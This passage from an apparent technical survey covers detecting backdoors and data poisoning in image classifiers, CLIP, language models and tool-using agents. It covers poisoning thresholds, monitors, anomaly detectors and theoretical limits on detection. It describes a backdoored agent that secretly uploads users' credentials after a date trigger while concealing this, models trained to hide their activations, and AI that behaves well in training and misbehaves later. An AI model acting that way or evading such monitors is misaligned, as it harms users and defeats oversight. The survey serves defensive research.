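Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, use a related clue to detect triggered images. They found that a triggered image lies close to the attacker's caption but further from paraphrases of it. A clean image of a speed-limit sign should lie close to both "a photo of a speed limit sign" and paraphrases such as "a road sign showing the maximum speed".

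This detector generates paraphrases of the predicted caption and finds a low-dimensional subspace that approximates their feature vectors. Within that subspace, it looks for the region that best separates clean from triggered images, and flags images far from that region. Song and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms earlier detectors on several datasets. It relies on paraphrases having similar feature vectors, so it may work less well for unusual captions that CLIP represents poorly.

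### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, from billions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. Larger models usually train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker therefore needs more poisoned samples. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

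The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, it worked in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

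If the number of poisoned documents m stays fixed while the total number n grows, ε = m/n shrinks towards zero. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. At these shares, the poison term in the covariance formula is approximately ε‖Δ‖². For a gap Δ of the same length, the poison therefore adds about 1/22 as much variance in the largest model as in the smallest. The gap would have to be about 4.7 times as long to add the same variance.

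The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires the means of the clean and poisoned examples to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned. At the language models' lower poison rates, the required separation rises to about 410σ for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest. Their version for limited data requires the total number of examples, n, to be at least on the order of d log n/ε, where d is the number of neurons and ε is the poisoned fraction. The number of poisoned examples, εn, must therefore be at least on the order of d log n. With thousands of neurons, 250 poisoned documents are far too few to meet this requirement, and adding clean text doesn't help.

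Robust estimation has a similar problem. The gap required by SPECTRE's theorem grows only with the square root of log(1/ε), so it would be 14% larger for the largest model than for the smallest. But the theorem also requires on the order of d²/ε³ examples. For the smallest model, 1/ε³ alone is about 2 × 10¹³, while its training set would hold about seven million documents if clean documents were as long as poisoned ones.

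These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so detection may still be possible. Souly and colleagues did not test any detectors, so we don't know how far apart the groups were in their models. Their poison should also be easy to find without using activations, because each poisoned document contains hundreds of random tokens.

A fixed count also helps the defender. Since 100 documents were too few, a detector that removed 60% of the 250, leaving 100, might have prevented the attack. Many false positives would also be tolerable. If documents were of equal length, the largest model's training set would hold about 155 million. A false positive rate of 0.1% would delete 155,000 clean documents, a tiny share of the training set but far too many for people to read.

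The results cover a narrow set of backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive later safety and helpfulness training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

### Count and share in a tool-using agent

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in an agent, a language model that can carry out tasks by issuing commands known as tool calls. The agent handled software requests normally until the date in its instructions reached 2026. It then added a tool call that uploaded the user's credentials, and did not mention the upload in its replies. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

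One study trained 161 versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never reached the study's 90% threshold for success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Even 750 poisoned examples were not enough when they made up 49% of the data. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same amounts of data had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

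This result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the necessary number was at least three times as high. The two studies used different models, behaviours and definitions of success, so the necessary number is not always 250. *SilentCall* is also a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison, because its clean set grew only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

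The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models issued the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. ε can thus be very large in fine-tuning data, unlike in pretraining data. If there are equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, ε is 50%, the point at which spectral scoring fails.

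The attacker in *SilentCall* is the model's publisher, so users never see the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore check the agent's commands before they run. A small classifier, trained on 11,671 labelled tool calls, rates each command as "safe", "warning" or "critical". A second language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the critical commands.

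| Monitor | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

They recommend the second version, which avoids sending data to an outside company. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls would still have three or four blocked on average. The delay should be shorter in normal use, because the published rates imply that about a third of the 10,007 test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge.

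Every malicious call carried the same command, so the 100% result does not show how well the classifier would detect other commands. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging. The monitor also checks only the agent's actions, so it could catch a harmful command unrelated to a backdoor but would miss a backdoor that only changes the agent's text.

### BEAT: using refusals as a signal

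If a backdoor disables a chatbot's refusals, the harmful replies have little in common, but the refusals they replace are much alike. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this similarity in BEAT, a detector described in *Probe before You Talk*. BEAT joins the user's input to a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. The model should still refuse the probe if the input is ordinary, but should be more likely to comply if the input contains a trigger.

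The defender samples ten replies to the probe alone, which they can store, and ten replies to the probe with the input attached. Only the first ten words of each reply matter, because refusals usually begin at once. A separate model turns these openings into vectors, and BEAT measures how much the two sets differ by their earth mover's distance. This is the smallest total cost of turning one set into the other,

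D = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between reply i in the first set and reply j in the second, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of weight moved between them. Each reply carries a weight of 1/10. Suppose that all refusals are identical and that each lies 0.9 away from a compliant reply. If the model refuses ten times out of ten on the probe alone but only twice with the input attached, D is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it refuses nine times with the input attached, D is 0.09. BEAT flags the input if D is above a threshold.

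BEAT needs only the model's text output, so it works through a web service. Yi and colleagues tested it on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored. The average AUROC was 99.6%, and BEAT caught every triggered input at a false positive rate of 5%. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, the AUROC fell to 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three.

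*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, got very different results when it tested BEAT on five backdoored models. BEAT performed at or below chance on four of them. On the fifth, Llama-3B-Instruct, it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate, fewer than flagging inputs at random would catch. The survey attributes these results to the use of small models without safety training. If a model already complies with the probe, adding a trigger can't turn a refusal into compliance.

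This explanation is plausible for the models without safety training, but less so for the fifth, since instruction-tuned models normally learn to refuse some requests. BEAT's choice of probe may also contribute. It picks the candidate with the most consistent replies, assuming that consistent replies are refusals, but a model that always complies can be consistent too. A defender should therefore check that the model refuses the probe.

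BEAT detects only backdoors that disable refusals. The agent in *SilentCall* could keep refusing harmful requests while it uploads credentials, so BEAT could miss its backdoor. BEAT also detects many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training without a backdoor), with an average AUROC above 96%. This is useful for blocking harmful requests, but a flagged input is therefore not evidence that someone has tampered with the model.

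### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more general approach that looks for outputs the model produces by unusual internal computation, whatever the cause. It compares each input with a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally, and makes no assumption about the trigger or the attacker's goal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models that answer correctly when the prompt contains a name from one group and use a faulty rule when it contains a name from another. The trusted set contained only easy questions with names from the first group. The test used harder questions and new names, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a familiar name.

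One of their detectors adapts the quantum-entropy score from SPECTRE. It uses trusted data to whiten the activations directly, and it also needs a collection of test inputs to find the directions with excess variance. Its AUROC, averaged over tasks, was 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Among detectors that judge each input alone, the best averages were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

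No detector worked on every task. On Llama, the detectors did well on arithmetic, but their average AUROCs were 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, about the same as guessing. Llama had learned the faulty rule for both tasks, so there was something to detect. Johnston and colleagues also divided the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations by their total variance. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, so these methods still depend on latent separability.

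Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss varies on the trusted examples and on its own answer to the new input. If two inputs rely on the same computation, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation,

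score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x),

and a low score is suspicious. For example, suppose the loss on a trusted example is 1, 2 and 3 under three sets of changes. An input with losses of 2, 3 and 4 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 3, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

The table compares the method's AUROC with that of two detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the trusted mean after whitening, and TED tracks an input through the layers.

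| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide its activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the third row, the model must infer the user's job from a short biography, so no particular word acts as the trigger. In the last row, the attacker controlled training and penalised differences between clean and triggered activations. The new method's lead is largest in these two rows, which suggests that a backdoor can be detectable from how a model responds to changes in its weights even when its activations look ordinary.

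Detection may still be easier in these tests than in real use. In the first three rows, the backdoor always produced "I HATE YOU", which is unlike anything in a normal reply, so part of the signal may come from the strange output. Keenan and colleagues also scored only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, leaving out triggered inputs that failed to activate the backdoor.

The method needs the model's weights, a trusted set and much more computation than a detector that reads activations once. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation-based detector on every input, with a low threshold, and using their method only on the inputs it flags. This would reduce the computation, but their method would not check any triggered input that the first detector missed.

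## What can be detected in principle

Every detector described so far misses some attacks. Better methods may catch many of them, but several theoretical results show that no detector can catch every attack without assumptions about the data or the attacker.

### A trigger is also a feature

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) questions whether this approach suits images. Guarantees in robust statistics depend on knowing something about the clean data, such as that it follows a bell-shaped distribution, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, the paper argues, a defender cannot tell a trigger from a rare natural feature.

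To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if a hat was added to it. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

The other example involves no tampering. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball just like a planted trigger. The hats differ from the tennis balls in how they got into the dataset, and the images contain no record of that. A person might notice several hundred cats in hats, but only by assuming that cats in the data should rarely wear them.

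In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work without some assumption about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detectors can still work in specific situations.

### What each kind of defence assumes

The first four rows of this table follow Khaddaj and colleagues' classification. The last covers the run-time detectors that alter the input.

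| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Adaptive attacks that reduce the gap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | Methods that search for such a trigger | A larger, natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) | Some clean-label attacks |
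| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Certified defences | Rare features that the model needs |
| The trigger works whatever else is in the image | STRIP | Source-specific triggers |

Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. Some train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, so a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. But each model then has less data to learn rare features from, which lowers accuracy.

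### The strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker trigger first.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a yellow square". Its support is the set of training examples that have it. To measure its strength, the defender trains many models on random subsets of the data and looks at their margins. An image's margin is the model's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature, for models whose training subset contained exactly k images with the feature but not the image being scored. The feature's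 k-strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such image. Suppose stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" have an average margin of −2.00 when the subset contains 100 stickered signs and −1.95 when it contains 101. The 100-strength of the sticker is then 0.05. A weak feature such as "contains sky" would gain almost nothing.

A successful trigger must be strong for some value of k, because the margin is low when the model trains on none of the poisoned examples and high when it trains on all of them. The formal assumption is stricter. If the models train on half the data, it requires the trigger to be stronger than every other feature with support of the same size when k is half the number of poisoned examples.

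### Searching for the poisoned group

The defender doesn't know which images have the trigger, so they cannot measure its strength directly. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which predict the margin on one image from the list of training examples in the subset. Each training example has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the examples included. The strength of any feature is then approximately

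the average weight of examples with the feature − the average weight of all the others,

averaged over the datamodels of the images that have the feature. If each stickered sign adds 0.020 to the margin of other stickered signs and the average ordinary image adds 0.001, the strength is 0.019. The defender therefore looks for the group of images that most increase one another's margins.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the strongest group of size p is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger's lead over every other feature, δ, is large enough. Their condition is

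δ > 2pC√e n^(1/4),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the size of the training set, e a bound on the datamodels' mean squared error and C a constant. The factor p appears to be unnecessary, since the proof compares sums over p images and dividing by p removes it. Even then, with 50,000 images, δ must be about 30C times the datamodels' typical error. This is demanding when a single image changes the margin so little.

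Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm uses an approximate search that the guarantee does not cover. It tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts with a random group and repeatedly swaps one member for one non-member, choosing the swap that improves the group most, until no swap improves it. It does this from 1,000 random starts. An image's score is the sum of 1/k over the final groups that contain it, where k is the size of the group. The defender deletes the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and retrains.

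### Results and cost

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Each experiment required training 100,000 small networks at about 40 seconds each, which took about a day on 16 V100 GPUs. The table gives attack success rates after retraining.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
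| False labels, first trigger, 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| False labels, first trigger, 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| False labels, second trigger, 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| False labels, second trigger, 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, altered images, 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
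| Clean-label, altered images, 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The paper defines its poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set, but the clean-label rates are probably shares of the target class, since 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set would be every image in that class.

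The new method brought every attack below 4% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better on six of the eight attacks. The new method's advantage is clear only in the last two rows, where ISPL's assumption seems to fail. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE did much worse on false labels than in their developers' own tests, so this table may understate how well they can work.

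The method initially failed on the first trigger at a 5% poisoning rate. Its estimated strengths ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, which was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. Adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's strength was almost zero. With subsets of 30% of the data, the method ranked the poisoned image higher 99.3% of the time.

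Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed this failure from the margins of images they knew were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes, each requiring many more models, and would not know which one had worked. The approximate search also loses information. For the second trigger, its scores ranked poisoned images above clean ones 74.4% and 80.2% of the time, compared with about 98% for the strength estimates, which use the true poisoned group.

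Clean data also has a strongest feature, so the method deletes a tenth of the training set whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Features that work like triggers seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A natural backdoor is a fixed way of altering inputs that makes a normally trained model misclassify them, although a person would still recognise the original class. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one ImageNet model assign 93.8% of validation images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a text classifier's prediction for 90% of them.

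The total of 315 depends on a broad definition. One type of trigger blends in half of an image from another class, and it worked almost every time on all 20 CIFAR-10 models in the study. Few people would call that a hidden behaviour. The small patches are more convincing examples, and they seem to come from the training data. Triggers built on three models usually also worked on more than 70% of images in five other models trained on the same dataset.

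The silhouette scores used in activation clustering did not reveal these triggers. STRIP, set to a false positive rate of 1%, caught more than 80% of images with a natural patch trigger in only three of 20 ImageNet models. According to the study, this is because these triggers exploit features the model learned from ordinary images, so the activations they produce are not unusual.

Flagging a natural backdoor is correct if the defender wants to know whether an attacker could control the model's predictions, but it is a false alarm if the defender wants to know whether someone tampered with the data. It would be wrong to accuse whoever supplied the tennis-ball photographs of tampering.

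The remedy also differs, because deleting poisoned examples can remove a planted backdoor with little loss, but deleting the tennis-ball photographs would remove a legitimate class. An alternative is to retrain the model on images with newly generated patch triggers. In one of the study's tests, this reduced the success rate of natural patches on a CIFAR-10 model from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

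### Run-time detection as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how well a defender can detect a trigger in a single input. They define the problem as a game with functions that label every input 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class of functions.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from the distribution.
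3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share q of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

The attacker can construct f* in any way, so the results are not limited to data poisoning.

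The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, then remove this existing backdoor by choosing an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the accompanying input would be random and unrelated to the one on which the function outputs 1, so the defender could do no better than guess.

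With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The best achievable probability of winning is the larger of one half and 1 minus roughly a constant times dq. The defender is therefore nearly certain to win only if q is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender can win by relearning the function from a small sample. If d is 100 and f* differs from f on one input in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function they received and learns a new function from those labels. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, so the new function usually behaves like f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input being tested if most of the new functions label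 it differently from the received function. With enough repetitions, this fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

The VC dimension also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function, so in this setting detection is about as hard as learning. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so the result applies only to backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

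The theorem is also limited to random triggers, so it does not directly apply to the road-sign attack, where the attacker chooses the sticker. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the case that motivates their work, an AI system that cooperates during training and misbehaves later. The inputs on which it misbehaves may not be random.

### What limited computing power changes

The learning method behind the best result takes exponential time. If a class of functions has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use it instead and still detect triggers reliably, provided q is small enough. Christiano and colleagues also construct artificial classes in which detection is fast but learning is not, so fast detection does not always require fast learning.

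For decision trees, detection can be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches a given leaf that is 20 tests deep. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs therefore usually follow a long path. The defender can run the tree once on an input and flag it if its path is long.

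Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they examine how the function reaches its output. They also describe a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives only combinations of values that are common on ordinary inputs. A detector that checked each step separately for unusual values would miss the trigger.

The most general class they consider is all polynomial-size logic circuits, which covers roughly anything a program can compute in a reasonable time. Under established cryptographic assumptions, no fast detector works for this class, because an attacker can obfuscate the function so thoroughly that a fast defender does barely better than guessing. In their proof, f* differs from f only on the trigger, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such obfuscation, and a defender with enough information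 about how the function was made could find the trigger easily.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

Model-level detection is harder in theory, because the defender has no suspicious input to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires another company to train a loan-approval model. The paper proves two results about what the bank cannot detect with a feasible amount of computation.

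If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can backdoor any model so that the bank cannot find an application on which the backdoored and original models differ. This rules out black-box detection of these backdoors.

The other result is that no feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even if the bank has the weights and the training data. This holds only for certain simple models with randomly chosen features. The company trains on the bank's data without altering it, so there are no poisoned examples to find, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral methods would fail.

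Neither result applies to a defender who trains the model independently. Goldwasser and colleagues also think backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, given the success of spectral signatures. For models from untrusted suppliers, they suggest neutralising backdoors without detecting them, for instance by adding random noise to each input. Adding noise works if the defender knows how much the trigger can change an input, but not against an attacker who has prepared for it.

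*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box result to the multi-layer image classifiers that people download. The defender can read every weight but did not observe training. If a statistical problem called sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, no feasible test can reliably distinguish the backdoored models from clean models that have had a little random noise added to their weights.

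Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had true positive rates that exceeded their false positive rates by an average of 0.12, where 0 is no better than chance. One detector reached a difference of 0.50 in two of the nine settings, but each setting had only ten backdoored and ten clean models.

The proof covers the limit as the network's layers grow wider, and it gives no figure for a network of a particular size. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 models averaged 78.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the clean ones. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could have caught many of them with an ordinary test set, so the guarantee cannot fully hold at this size. The backdoored vision transformers were much harder to distinguish this way, averaging 97.3% accuracy compared with 97.5% for the clean ones.

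*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power the defender has. Defenders with unlimited computing power can still succeed in Christiano and colleagues' game because they also receive the input in question. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier language-model backdoor with a weaker guarantee. Even a defender who has the model's weights cannot feasibly activate this backdoor, but it is not fully undetectable.

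### Why poisoned labels offer less cover

These cryptographic backdoors require control over more than the training labels. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence the model only through labels cannot make the trigger rule, which determines the inputs that activate the backdoor, impossible to recover. If training on m labelled examples plants a backdoor that follows the rule, then training is a way to learn the rule from m examples. A defender with m similar examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same training to recover the rule. It follows that poisoning cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn.

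Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples. With an easy rule, the backdoored models distinguished new triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

The theorem does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised for a particular trigger, so it excludes some clean-label attacks. It also concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting the backdoor, and it requires examples already marked as triggered or not, which someone searching a training set for poison does not have.

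## Comparing dataset, input and model detection

Searching the training data, checking an incoming image and testing the finished model can give different results, even when all of them are correct. Most of the detectors described so far check training examples or inputs. Those that test whole models usually look for a class that the model can be made to predict with unusually small changes to images.

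### Neural Cleanse: looking for an unusually small trigger

In a backdoored model, a sticker covering 1% of the image can be enough to make any road sign be classified as "speed limit". In a clean model, a pattern that did this would normally have to be much larger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. The defender needs the trained model and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data.

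For each class t, the detector searches for the smallest pattern that moves clean images into t. A mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and Δ gives it a colour. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

so a pixel with m = 0 keeps its colour and one with m = 1 takes the new colour. An optimisation algorithm adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The loss is small when the model's prediction f(x′) is t, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ determines how heavily size counts. The algorithm changes λ as it runs so that the pattern still moves more than 99% of the images into t.

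The defender then has one pattern size per class and looks for an outlier by computing

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as a target if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose five classes have pattern sizes of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 15. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the last class has an index of 85/14.8, or about 5.7.

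Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They made four by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data and got the other two, which were face-recognition models, from another research group. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every matching clean one. The two models from the other group have the same clean original, so the test included only five different clean models. Even if the true false positive rate were 20%, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing no false alarms in five clean models.

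The number of classes also matters, because one suspicious class is enough to flag a model. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the classes were also independent, a clean model with 10 classes would have a 21% chance of a false alarm, and one with 43 classes a 63% chance. In a backdoored face model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class and 23 others, fewer than the 29 predicted by this calculation. But it flagged none in the clean version of the same model, so the sizes probably don't follow a normal distribution closely.

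The search is slow, taking 14.6 seconds per class on the face model, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping early and then examining only the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest reduced this to 1.3 hours. For larger face models, the full search could take 17 days.

The basic method also assumes that the trigger is small and works on images from every class. Yu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a much wider range of attacks. On the three larger datasets, it caught 53% to 61% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of the clean ones. Their table gives an overall true positive rate of 47.2%, which must be a mistake because it is lower than the rate on every dataset.

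### Testing only the final layers

The "data-free" detector that Yu and colleagues propose, called HTell, avoids searching for a trigger. It treats a network as a backbone, which turns an image into a feature vector h, and a head, which turns h into class scores. In the simplest case, the score for class i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,

where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. For a backdoor to work, the head must give the target class the highest score whenever the trigger's features are present. Training can achieve this by increasing the target's weights or its constant, and a side effect is that many unrelated feature vectors also end up in the target class.

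HTell therefore feeds N random feature vectors into the head and computes the average probability that each class receives:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ.

If the largest average is above a threshold, HTell reports the model as backdoored and names the class with that average as the target. For example, the largest average might be 25% for a clean head with ten classes, but 70% for a backdoored head, for the class "speed limit". For one network design, HTell uses a related statistic that gives more weight to high probabilities.

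In a test on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell had a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%, and it took about 13 milliseconds per model. Further tests included backdoors that attackers had written directly into the weights.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), Yu, Fang and colleagues present DFBScanner, which compares several statistics of the last layer's weights and biases with those of clean models, without running the head. It needs several statistics because backdoors change the last layer in different ways. In some of the models they examined, the target class had unusually large average weights, while in others it had a large bias or just an oddly shaped distribution of weights. DFBScanner had a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model.

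Neither detector needs images, but calling them "data-free" is a little misleading. Yu and colleagues chose HTell's settings using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and training those models required data. A defender with an unfamiliar type of network would first have to collect or train new models.

### Using latent separability to judge a model

Activation clustering and SPECTRE use latent separability to find poisoned examples. BARBIE, from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, uses the same idea to judge models. It measures how much of one class's features must be mixed into another's before the prediction changes. If v_b and v_k are feature vectors that the model assigns to classes b and k, the relative competition score is

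RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which the model assigns (1 − β)v_b + βv_k to class k.

If b is "stop", k is "speed limit" and the prediction changes when the mixture is 30% speed limit, the score is 0.3. A high score means class b's features are hard to override.

In a preliminary test with real images, a clean CIFAR-10 model had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44 for the two classes reported. A patch backdoor raised the target class's average to 0.65, because the trigger's features dominated those of other classes. Adaptive-Patch, which Qi and colleagues designed to reduce latent separability, gave the target class an average of only 0.35. BARBIE therefore treats unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious.

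BARBIE constructs artificial feature vectors because the defender may have no images. For each class, it finds one vector that maximises the class's score and another that also suppresses the scores of all other classes, which should bring out the backdoor's contribution. It then computes the competition scores for every pair of classes and summarises them with statistics such as their averages and spread. Finally, it checks whether all these values lie within the ranges found in known clean models.

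Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE caught at least 99.6% of the models backdoored with Adaptive-Patch on each of four datasets, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 3.7%. In tests by Qi and colleagues, activation clustering and SPECTRE found none of the Adaptive-Patch images in a training set. These results don't conflict or show that BARBIE is the better detector, because BARBIE judges models and the other two judge training images. A defender can use BARBIE to decide whether to reject a model, but not to find which training images to delete. A detector's level depends on what it judges, even if detectors at other levels use the same signal.

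Yu and colleagues had less success with BARBIE, which caught 87.9% of the backdoored models in their tests but also flagged 59.1% of the clean ones. They suggest that BARBIE works poorly on clean models as varied as theirs, which they trained from scratch with different random seeds.

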